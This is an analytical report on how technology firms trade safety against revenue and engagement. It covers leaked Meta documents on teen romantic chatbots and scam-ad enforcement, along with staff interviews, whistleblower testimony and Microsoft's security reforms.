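| January 2024 | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | Creating U18 romantic characters for adults is neither advisable nor defensible |
| In reply | Antigone Davis, head of global safety | Safety staff should push to block such characters, which sexualise minors |
| February 2024 | An employee whose name the filing hides | Mark Zuckerberg wants explicit conversations blocked for at least younger teens, and no romance between adults and U18 characters |
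| 20 February 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Zuckerberg wants Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations |
| March 2024 | An employee | Staff "pushed hard" for parental controls, but managers of generative AI refused and said this was Zuckerberg's decision |
| Date not reported | Nick Clegg, then head of global policy | Sexual interactions may become teenagers' main use of the companions, and Meta should ask whether it wants to be known for that |

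The state argues that Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, rejected its safety staff's recommendations, but Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages the filing cites. The evidence on parental controls is third-hand: an employee reported what managers had said about Zuckerberg's decision. Managers sometimes use the chief executive's name to end an argument. But two people familiar with the meetings told Reuters in 2025 that Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Their account makes the employee's message more believable, though it doesn't mention parental controls.

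Stone accused the state of selecting documents to create a false impression. He added that even these documents "clearly show" Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not create under-18 characters for romance. The documents do show this. On the second point, Zuckerberg reportedly held the same view as Sinha and Davis, so the safety staff did not lose every argument.

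But the two sides are partly talking about different things. Zuckerberg's reported limit covered explicit conversations with "at least younger teens", which left room for romantic conversations with teenagers. In the same exchange as the message on parental controls, employees wrote that colleagues were working on "Romance AI chatbots" for users under 18. The rules that leaked in 2025 also allowed romantic conversations with minors but forbade some sexual descriptions. It is therefore hard to believe that the romantic examples were only a mistake, although none of the reported messages mentions the rulebook.

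The papers show that Meta's most senior child-safety staff objected in writing around the time of the launch, and that a member of its top management warned of a backlash. Engadget reports that Meta announced plans for new parental controls in October 2025 and, in January 2026, barred teenagers from its AI characters until those controls were ready. The ban came 22 months after the employee wrote that managers had refused parental controls.

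The case also revealed some of Meta's own tests. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, the state's expert witness, cited internal tests in which chatbots broke Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time. Red teams try to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary use was probably much lower. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) covers tests of a product that had not been released. Launch review is meant to find serious faults and hold back products that have them, so such results would be damaging only if Meta released the product without fixing the faults.

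### Scam advertisements

Horwitz's reports on scams, also on the Pulitzer Prizes website, draw on four years of documents from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams. In the first, from 6 November 2025, he reported an internal projection that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Staff also estimated that every day users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads, which showed clear signs of fraud. These ads brought in about $7 billion a year, or roughly an eighth of a cent per showing.

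**The threshold.** Meta's automated systems estimate the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if that chance was at least 95%. To see what this implies, let W be the cost of wrongly banning an honest advertiser, M the cost of leaving a fraudster active, and p the chance of fraud. A ban does more good than harm when

pM > (1 − p)W

Meta's 95% threshold makes sense only if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster, because 0.95 divided by 0.05 is 19. If the two mistakes were equally bad, Meta would ban at 50%. Among 1,000 advertisers with a 90% chance of fraud each, Meta's rule would leave about 900 fraudsters active to spare about 100 honest businesses.

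A wrongful ban can ruin a small shop that depends on Facebook for customers, so a threshold above 50% is reasonable. The calculation also assumes that the estimates are accurate and that Meta can only ban an advertiser or do nothing, but Meta could instead charge suspected fraudsters more. M is then the harm that a fraudster still does after paying the higher price, so the ratio of 19 doesn't apply to the harm an unrestricted fraudster would do.

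Profit-seeking could also produce the same threshold. Suppose a ban costs Meta an advertiser's revenue r whether or not the advertiser is honest, and Meta bears a share λ of the harm h that a fraudster does. If p is the probability that the advertiser is a fraudster, Meta gains from a ban when pλh is greater than r. If Meta bore a fifth of the harm and banned at 95%, bearing all of it would lower its most profitable threshold to 19%. Nobody outside Meta knows the true share, but the example illustrates how a threshold that looks like a technical setting can depend on how much of the harm Meta bears.

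According to a 2024 document, Meta required at least eight flags for financial fraud before blocking a small advertiser, and some large spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. Meta staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the about 100,000 valid reports of scam messages that users submitted each week, and hoped to reduce that to 75%.

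Advertisers on Meta compete for space in an auction. Under a policy introduced in 2024, suspected fraudsters who fall below the threshold for a ban must pay more to win. Suppose a fraudster used to buy 100,000 showings at $10 per thousand, for $1,000, and now wins 60,000 at $15 per thousand, for $900. Users would see 40% fewer of the fraudster's ads, while Meta would lose 10% of its income from the fraudster. Stone said that the policy aimed to make suspects less competitive, and that tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower total ad revenue. If so, the policy helped users and was not a way to raise revenue. But victims receive none of the extra money from the higher prices, and the scams that survive may be those that earn the most per victim.

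Meta's ad personalization can also make the harm worse. According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because the system treats the click as a sign of interest. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, naive users similarly attract more ads because the ads mislead them.

In February 2025, a manager told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers that its actions must not cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue in the first half of the year. Meta's revenue in those six months was about $90 billion, so this revenue guardrail was about $135 million. Higher-risk scam ads brought in about $3.5 billion in half a year. The team could have blocked about 4% of these ads by value, assuming it blocked no other ads and Meta lost all the income from the blocked ones. The manager noted that the guardrail also covered harmless ads blocked by mistake, which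 left even less for scams.

That 4% may be too low, because another advertiser usually takes the space of a blocked ad. If the replacement paid 80% as much, each dollar of blocked scam ads would cost Meta only 20 cents, and $135 million would be enough to block about 19%. The reported documents do not show whether Meta counted the loss before or after replacement.

Stone said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails", and a forecast that managers treat as a ceiling has much the same effect as a hard limit. Meta's targets partly support Stone's account. Executives planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would be difficult if 0.15% limited the whole company's effort. Still, 7.3% of Meta's 2025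 revenue would be $14.7 billion, not much less than the $16 billion projected for 2024, because total revenue had grown.

**Meta's objections.** Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads. Meta told Platformer (*Meta has a scam problem*) that the true share was below 10% but gave no other figure. This objection applies more to the $16 billion figure than to the threshold or the guardrail. Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. The drop in reports may well reflect a drop in scams, but users may also stop reporting if Meta seldom responds.

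Platformer notes that the firms are hard to compare because no platform publishes how common scams are on it. It nevertheless takes Google's removal of 415 million scam ads in 2024 as a sign that Meta does worse. That number is ambiguous, since Google sells more ads and more removals can also mean more scams. Meta's internal comparisons, which were not written for a court, are better evidence. In April 2025, its staff reviewed fraudsters' forums and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Consultants whom Meta hired to study its Chinese business likewise found TikTok stricter and Google more thorough in checking identities.

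### What happened when Meta tried harder

Meta's experience in China comes closest to a before-and-after test. Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion on Meta's ads in 2024, mostly to reach customers abroad, and Meta calculated that about 19% of that came from scams and other banned ads. A special team reduced the share to 9% in the second half of the year. The team was then asked to pause its work because of a change in strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", according to a late-2024 document. Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%.

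Stone replied that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary. He said that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China, and that Meta had shifted resources to the worst harms worldwide. Moving staff to worse problems can be sensible even if scams increase in one country. But other documents mention money directly. In May 2025, staff found that 800 Chinese accounts had brought in $28 million from banned ads in a month, and that more than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with special protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high".

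Verifying every advertiser's identity would have been a more general remedy, and staff estimated that Meta could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks. They expected worldwide verification to cost about $2 billion and reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion on 2024 figures. Meta chose what staff called a "reactive only" policy of verifying all advertisers only where the law required it. Google had announced universal verification in 2020 and reported in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's revenue now came from verified advertisers.

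Taiwanese regulators threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profit in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to verify advertisers before the deadline. For scam ads in general, staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion, which is less than two months' income from higher-risk scam ads. According to a November 2024 document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent, although Stone denies that this was company policy. These documents fit the prediction that firms respond to the cost of the next offence.

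Taiwan's government reports that investment scam ads then fell by 96%, but it had also built its own system to detect them. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. Meta's staff also found that its system showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. Because this moved the revenue and part of the harm elsewhere, one country's rule can look more successful than it is.

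Meta also influenced how the problem looked to regulators. In Japan, its staff repeated the searches that officials were likely to make in the Ad Library, Meta's public database of ads, and deleted the scams they found. They wrote that they wanted such ads to be "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Stone replied that Meta also removed the ads from its platforms, which benefits users. But the database became a poor sample of what users saw, because Meta had removed scams most thoroughly from the searches officials were likely to make.

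The older papers give mixed support to the prediction that firms correct harms to paying customers first. In 2022, Meta rated scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to focus on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because impersonation upset advertisers and public figures. Yet by early 2023 it had laid off the whole team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Safety staff also had to limit their computing use while Meta invested in virtual reality and AI.

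### The halted Facebook study

In November 2025, lawyers for American school districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap filed a brief that quotes documents about Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey company Nielsen examined what happens when people leave Facebook. According to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025), people who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Dawn says the project also covered Instagram, while Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) mentions only Facebook. The study concerned Facebook as a whole, so it could not separate the effects of the AI that ranks the feed from the effects of friends' posts or lack of sleep.

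The school districts say Meta then cancelled further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. Privately, staff assured Clegg that the findings were valid, and one compared silence about them to the tobacco industry's. The districts also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Stone said that Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed. In posts quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*, he said it was a pilot for a larger project and had found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. This objection is serious because the study couldn't use a placebo, as drug trials do. People know when they have left Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. The larger project could have tested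 the objection by comparing people with different expectations, but Meta gave up that chance when it stopped the study.

Other evidence made the result of Meta's pilot plausible. Earlier in 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues had published an experiment in which they paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being. The internal documents therefore matter more for showing how Meta handled an unwelcome result than for the result itself.

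The brief contains similar claims about Meta's other research. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) reports that Meta's researchers allegedly found "severe" problematic use among 3.1% of Facebook users and "mild" problems among 55%, but that Meta published only the lower figure. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes later documents in which Meta set a goal of making academics "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to worse mental health. It also reports that Meta rejected internal efforts to study teenagers' health.

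Jacobs's *Meta shut down an internal study* lists further allegations from the brief. Meta allegedly removed users for sexual exploitation only after catching them more than a dozen times, and allegedly often blocked tests of stricter features for teenagers because they might hurt growth. The second allegation is what we would expect if engagement targets delay safety fixes. Meta says that the lawyers took the documents out of context and that its safety tools are broadly effective. Most of the documents were still not public in July 2026, partly because Meta was contesting how much to unseal, so outsiders could not check its claim about context.

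### Papers from other firms

The same lawsuits have produced some material on Google. According to The Markup, the plaintiffs' slides quote an internal YouTube discussion in which accounts of children too young for the service had been active for an average of 938 days, more than two and a half years, before detection. The average covers only accounts that YouTube eventually found, so it does not show how many YouTube missed. A YouTube spokesman called the slide "a cherry-picked view of a much larger safety framework" and said the company uses several tools to find such accounts. In a statement quoted by Legal Reader, Google also argues that YouTube is a streaming service rather than a social network and gives families tools to control their children's use.

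TikTok's best-known internal documents became public by accident in October 2024, when NPR reported on passages that Kentucky's attorney general had failed to redact properly in a complaint against the company. TikTok had tested a tool that reminded teenagers to stop after an hour, and their average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Staff measured the tool's success partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. TikTok accused the state of quoting outdated documents out of context. But whatever the tool's designers intended, reducing use by a minute and a half a day does little for teenagers.

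New Mexico has also sued Snap, Snapchat's owner. Its complaint quotes employees discussing roughly 10,000 user reports of sexual blackmail a month in 2022, which they thought were only a small fraction of the abuse. Snap denies the state's claims. Hughes (2026) reports in *Meta points to other companies’ issues* that Meta cited this case in its own defence, arguing that it has some of the industry's best child-safety practices. The lawsuit against Snap is weak evidence for that, since both companies could be doing badly.

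The best-known Amazon document concerns advertising in its shop. The FTC alleged, in a complaint released with fewer redactions in November 2023, that Jeff Bezos had told executives to "accept more defects", Amazon's term for irrelevant ads in search results, because the extra ads were so profitable. Amazon disputes the FTC's case. Irrelevant ads do much less harm than fraud, but if the allegation is true, Amazon, a retailer with growing ad income, weighed revenue against its users' interests much as Meta did.

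In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training large models. Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief as a reason to invest in OpenAI. The email became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, in which no one was seeking documents about safety. It is evidence of competitive pressure on Microsoft but does not describe how the company tests Copilot.

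The clearest example involving Apple comes from another competition case, brought by the game company Epic. In 2020 Eric Friedman, who led Apple's anti-fraud work, wrote to a colleague that Facebook focused on trust and safety but was bad at privacy, while at Apple "our priorities are the inverse". He thought this had made Apple's services the greatest platform for distributing child sexual abuse images. This was one manager's opinion in a private chat, but it suggests that a firm that markets its phones on privacy can neglect harms that are hard to detect without looking at what users store. In 2021 Apple announced a system to detect child sexual abuse images in its online photo storage, but it abandoned the system the following year, after privacy researchers and campaigners objected.

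## What staff say: interviews, surveys and testimony

Many decisions about a launch happen in conversation, or when an engineer guesses what a manager wants to hear and keeps quiet. Internal documents can miss these decisions, and only the people involved can describe them. Since 2019, researchers have interviewed or surveyed several thousand people who build AI. They usually ask about "responsible AI" or "ethics", terms that cover fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety work.

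Four older studies introduced most of the ideas in this field. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) studied "ethics owners", the staff whom technology companies had begun to put in charge of ethics. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reported what such staff said helped and hindered them. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) examined how they get anything done without formal authority. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reported what software engineers in general said they do when a task troubles them. A later review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), covered 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025.

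| Study | People | Employers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Well-known companies with over 1,000 staff and offices in California | Interviews and observation of meetings |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, of whom 21 in the US | 19 organisations | Interviews in late 2019, then a workshop |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 staff or more | Interviews |
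| Widder and colleagues | 115, of whom 21 also gave interviews | Firms of all sizes; 35 people worked at firms with 1,000 staff or more | Open survey, May to August 2022 |
| Deng and colleagues | 161 studies | Mostly American and European | Review |

The interviewers kept the employers' names secret, so nobody can tell which accounts describe Google and which describe Meta.

### How safety work loses out

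Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams were mostly agreeable and often keen to help. The staff ran into trouble when a recommendation would take extra time or lower a metric for which the product team had a target.

Employees told Metcalf and colleagues that their companies reward revenue, launches, clicks and time spent. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners that the researchers attended, someone raised the difficulty of getting ethics into annual performance reviews. Staff in the study by Rakova and colleagues had to describe their work in terms of clicks or new users, even when those numbers had little to do with it.

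A team that judges a safety fix by product metrics will usually see any harm to the product and miss the safety benefit. Suppose a company gives a fix to a million users and compares them with a million others. If the fix lowers the share who return within a week from 50% to 49.5%, the test will easily detect the drop. If the fix also halves a serious harm that affects one user in 100,000, the company will see about five cases instead of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. The company may then reject the fix even though everyone involved is honest and competent.

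Ali and colleagues describe an intern, whom they call James, at a company whose revenue depended on engagement. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its product unchanged than by slowing it down. James never saw evidence strong enough to prove this.

Late reviews make problems even harder to fix. According to Ali and colleagues, executives set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind, and product teams often consult the ethics staff only after they have trained the model. In a 12-week project, for example, a reviewer might find in week ten that the training data is at fault. If new data and retraining take four weeks, the product manager must either launch two weeks late or launch with the fault. Finding the fault in week three would not have delayed the launch. Staff who were consulted early reported good experiences. Newer studies suggest that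 the problem persists. In research from 2024 and 2025 that Deng and colleagues review, practitioners said that unreasonable deadlines had limited them to superficial tests for bias.

Frequent reorganisations also disrupt safety work. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. Sometimes a company dissolves the whole team. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recounts that Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and said that such staff now worked inside the product teams. The layoffs came in March 2023, a month after Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot, though the company kept its Office of Responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI. Twitter, now X, cut its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon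 Musk bought the company. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led that team, was one of Rakova's co-authors.

Moving specialists into product teams could solve the problem of late review, because they would be present from the first week. But their new manager is usually the person responsible for the launch date. Holmstrom and Milgrom advised separating work that is easy to measure from work that isn't, and this kind of reorganisation puts the two together.

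Without formal authority, staff have to rely on personal influence. One employee, Dave, told Ali and colleagues that he found out who was influential on a team before presenting his results. Another, Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. These tactics often work, but staff end up spending their time with people who already care, and some stop working with indifferent teams. The products that most need a review may therefore be the least likely to get one. When a reorganisation moves a sympathetic manager, staff have to build support again.

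The same researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own firm. Of the six who replied, only one had. The sample is tiny and comes from the researchers' own contacts, but it is consistent with specialists knowing a few teams well and never reaching the rest.

Metcalf and colleagues partly blame beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that talented engineers can master any subject, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best solutions. People who think this way may work hard on an ethical problem, but they tend to turn it into a checklist and consider it solved once they have ticked every box. Metcalf and colleagues compare the danger with the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, before which NASA engineers and managers followed careful procedures and gradually came to treat warning signs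 as normal.

### What engineers can refuse

An engineer can refuse a task, but whether the refusal succeeds depends heavily on how much the employer would lose by accepting it. Widder and colleagues distinguish concerns about a bug, a feature, a whole product and the company's reason for existing. Managers often welcome bug reports. One engineer who noticed a problem in safety simulations for construction cranes prompted a big investigation. At the other extreme, a worker at a payday lender saw no point in complaining because he objected to payday lending itself.

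People in the study refused in several ways. Some did the work badly on purpose or only pretended to do it. Others asked for another project, which is easier for senior staff and in companies with many products. A few threatened to leave. One man told his manager that he would rather be fired than release a rushed update to hospital software, and management reconsidered the update. Another was told to round map coordinates in a way that could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He suggested an alternative, but the client rejected it. His manager then threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

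Resigning protects the engineer's conscience but may not protect anyone else. One contractor turned down a job and learned that the company had hired someone else. In two other cases, the person who left was so hard to replace that the project probably failed or the client cancelled it.

Savings, family support and a secure right to live in the country made refusal easier. Workers on American H-1B visas who quit or lost their jobs had to find new ones quickly or leave the country. Some engineers found it harder to confront a boss they liked, and one said that working remotely had made it easier to object.

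The survey closed in August 2022, when programmers could still expect to find new work within weeks. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon each announced thousands of job cuts in the next six months. Engineers answering the same questions today might feel less able to refuse.

### What helped

Executive backing matters most in these accounts, because it brings money, time and protection from angry product managers. A former ethics worker called Morgan told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would support her team if it got in the way of a launch. Rakova and colleagues describe a few companies where employees persuaded leaders to make responsible AI a company-wide priority, after which money and staff were easier to get. But backing that depends on one executive can disappear when that executive leaves.

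A small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked under a more formal system, in which product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start and then get a committee's approval for any "sensitive use". Microsoft uses the same phrase for its reviews, though the study does not name the company. These employees usually viewed the process favourably, and one said it caught problems that untrained staff would have missed.

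Participants in the workshop held by Rakova and colleagues wanted to give employees, committees and directors a veto that commercial considerations could not override. These participants already cared about the subject, and nobody has tested their recommendation. Staff opinion therefore gives some support to the prediction that a power to block launches reduces the influence of engagement targets, but comparisons between companies give very little.

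Safety goals in performance reviews address the incentive problem directly. Someone once advised Dave that a chief executive who made ethics one of the company's main metrics would change everything. Some companies have moved a little in this direction. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which some employees' performance targets include good documentation of continuous model testing, and those employees keep up the work even though it is laborious. The risk is that staff will concentrate on writing documents. Many practitioners in the reviewed studies already fear that their work is becoming a box-ticking exercise.

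Outside pressure gives employees arguments that their managers will accept. Practitioners ranked privacy first among their concerns in all four of the review's surveys that asked for a ranking, which Deng and colleagues connect with existing privacy laws. Work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies once customers visibly demanded it. Both findings fit the theory that firms do more safety work when a harm costs them money or paying customers ask for the work.

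Large companies also do better than start-ups in this literature, because start-ups struggling to survive have little time or staff to spare for such work. This supports the economic argument that incumbents have reason to be careful, at least compared with small rivals.

Deng and colleagues find progress since 2023. More firms have specialist jobs, standard tests for unfair treatment of different groups, internal audits and oversight committees. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which could incline them to see progress, but they also fault the industry on staffing, time and money.

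Evidence from Asia is limited, as only nine of the studies included participants there. One of them, from 2023, compared Chinese and American practitioners and found the Chinese practitioners more optimistic about big data and less worried about its risks. They may really have been more confident, or they may have had more reason to avoid criticising their employers and government. We can learn little from these studies about practice inside ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba.

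### Witnesses who gave their names

Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook until 2015, responsible for tools to protect users, and advised Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In 2021 he worked on a survey of about 238,000 Instagram users. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. On 5 October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about the harm that young users were reporting. He told a Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that the executives had failed to act. He was also a witness at the 2026 trial in Oakland, California, over social media and young people.

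Meta replied in 2023 that surveys like this one had led it to create new features, such as warnings on hurtful comments. But Béjar's main complaint was that Meta measured the wrong thing. In late 2021 Meta reported that bullying and harassment made up five or six of every 10,000 views of content on Instagram. Even when the rate per view is that low, seeing such content can be a common experience. A teenager who sees 2,000 posts a week would come across about one post containing bullying or harassment, and if chance alone decided who saw them, two thirds of these teenagers would see at least one in any given week.

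Béjar had direct knowledge of the survey, and he testified in court under oath and subject to cross-examination. He wrote his email before the main lawsuits, so he did not invent his concerns for them. But he left before Meta released its chatbots, so his experience there is not direct evidence of how the company tests them.

Two former Meta virtual-reality researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to the Senate in September 2025 that the company's lawyers had restricted and altered research on harm to children. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults in virtual reality had repeatedly propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his superior ordered him to delete the recording. *The Washington Post* reported that Meta's written account of the study left out the teenager's statement.

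Meta called the allegations "nonsense", said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since 2022, and noted that privacy law can require it to delete data about children under 13. Such a requirement could justify deleting the recording, but it would hardly prevent the researchers from mentioning the incident without names. The witnesses complained about what the lawyers allowed researchers to ask and write, so the number of approved studies does not settle the dispute either.

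Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft who did not work on AI safety, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time in late 2023. He found that it produced violent and sexualised pictures even when users had not asked for them. He reported this internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which had made the underlying model. When he published an open letter to OpenAI, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. In March 2024 he wrote to the FTC and to Microsoft's board, asking Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards.

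Microsoft said that it had proper internal channels for such reports. Within days of Jones's letter to the FTC, CNBC found that the company had blocked several of the prompts he had complained about. His evidence is unusually easy to check, because CNBC could enter the same prompts and see similar pictures. It is less useful for explaining why Microsoft had not acted earlier, because he was outside the teams responsible for the product and could not see what they had discussed.

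Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but a carelessly made AI product may be legal. California's SB 53 protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to manage such risks. It would not cover a volunteer like Jones, who was worried about offensive and sexualised pictures.

### Letters and protests

Employees are harder to ignore when they act together. Their clearest success is still the 2018 protest against Google's drone contract, but thousands of people objected and the contract was small compared with Google's advertising income. In 2024 *Time* reported that about 200 Google DeepMind employees, some 5% of the staff, had signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Google did not end them, and in April of that year it had also dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli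 government.

Microsoft dismissed employees too, after protests in 2025 over its work for the Israeli military. It later withdrew some services from one military unit, but *The Guardian* had reported on surveillance in the meantime, so the withdrawal cannot be credited to the employees alone. In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon workers signed a letter criticising the company's rush into AI. They were fewer than one in a thousand of its employees, and they were as concerned about the climate and jobs as about the safety of Amazon's products.

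Staff sometimes oppose safety measures. In August 2021 Reuters reported that Apple employees had posted more than 800 internal messages about the company's plan to detect child sexual abuse images. Many feared that governments would use the system for censorship or arrests. An open company culture can therefore strengthen opposition to a safety measure as well as support for one.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies not to punish staff who criticise them over risks. In July 2026 an employee letter, "Pacing the Frontier", addressed the speed of AI development. A company can cancel a contract on its own, but it may fall behind if it slows development alone. A letter about pace therefore has to influence several companies or a government, and its signatories have less leverage than employees who refuse to work on one project.

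### Who speaks and what they remember

Everyone quoted so far chose to speak. Suppose product teams have overruled 200 of 1,000 safety staff. If 10% of those 200 agree to an interview and only 2% of the other 800 do, researchers will interview 20 people who were overruled and 16 who were not. More than half of the sample will then report an experience that only a fifth of the staff have had.

Interviews can also understate problems, because the people with the worst experiences may be the least free to describe them. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people to obtain 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Widder and colleagues deliberately recruited engineers who had ethical concerns, and they warn that their results cannot show how common any concern is.

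A broader survey suggests that people other than activists share such concerns. According to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), over half of 421 software developers surveyed in 2024 had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. But regret is a vague measure, and the figure covers software in general.

Some of the apparent progress over time may also come from a change in who was interviewed. Researchers before 2023 often interviewed volunteers and enthusiasts because specialist jobs were rare, while later researchers could recruit people whose employers had created such jobs. One study in the review by Deng and colleagues avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, though their accounts are better evidence of a change in attitudes than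 of a change in products.

Hindsight affects what staff remember. A tester who raised ten concerns will remember the one that came true and may forget the nine that didn't. Records made at the time are the best protection against this, so Béjar's email, Jones's letters and the written objections of Meta's safety staff to romantic chatbots are stronger evidence than later recollections. Most of the interviews have no such records to support them. They show convincingly how a deadline or a metric can override a safety concern, but not how often that happens at Google or Amazon.

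### Microsoft's security overhaul

Microsoft's attempt to reform its security culture provides better evidence on some of these points, because outsiders investigated the failure and the company published measurements afterwards. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department discovered the attack from activity logs that Microsoft supplied at the time only to customers with a more expensive licence.

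The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body, concluded in April 2024 that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It advised Microsoft to consider postponing new cloud features until security had improved substantially. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports the same kind of restriction.

Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee, told ProPublica in June 2024 that he had warned colleagues for years about a weakness in a Microsoft login product, and that they had resisted a fix partly because they feared losing government business. After those warnings, Russian hackers exploited the weakness in the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020. Microsoft said that it takes security reports seriously and reviews each one.

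In May 2024 Satya Nadella told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. From July, cybersecurity determined a third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's cash bonus, and Microsoft made security a priority in every employee's performance review. Nadella also asked the board to reduce his own bonus for the year to June 2024. He received a bonus of $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million, but his total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, mostly in shares. The reduction was about 7% of his pay for the year, which makes it more a public gesture than a strong incentive.

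Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the programme. By April 2025, 92% of employees' accounts used phishing-resistant login methods, and five of the programme's 28 objectives were nearly complete. In November 2025 the company said its engineers' attitudes to security had improved by nine points in internal surveys since early 2024.

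These figures suggest a serious effort, but Microsoft chose and reported them, and most measure precautions rather than successful attacks. Nobody can separate the effect of the bonuses from the effects of the engineers, the training and the public embarrassment. In July 2025 hackers broke into about 400 organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first fix proved incomplete. The attack affected customers' own servers, while much of the reform concerned Microsoft's cloud. The review board could not return to check because the government had dismissed its members that January.

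Less than three weeks after Nadella's message, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that takes frequent screenshots so that AI can search them later. Security researchers showed that other software could easily read the stored information. Microsoft postponed the release in June 2024, encrypted the data, made the feature optional and released it in April 2025. The new priorities had not stopped the company from announcing an unsafe design, but managers accepted a long delay once outsiders exposed it.

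Security is probably easier to reform than most AI safety work. Engineers largely agree on what counts as a security flaw, they can count the accounts that lack a safeguard, and businesses and governments pay for protection and may leave if they don't get it. There is no comparable standard for a chatbot that makes a lonely person more dependent, and that person may be a satisfied customer. Some controls, such as activity logs and limits on access to data, help with both security and AI safety. For harms that these controls don't address, the bonus could even be a distraction, because it rewards executives only for cybersecurity.

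## Experiments on engagement, sales and advertising as targets

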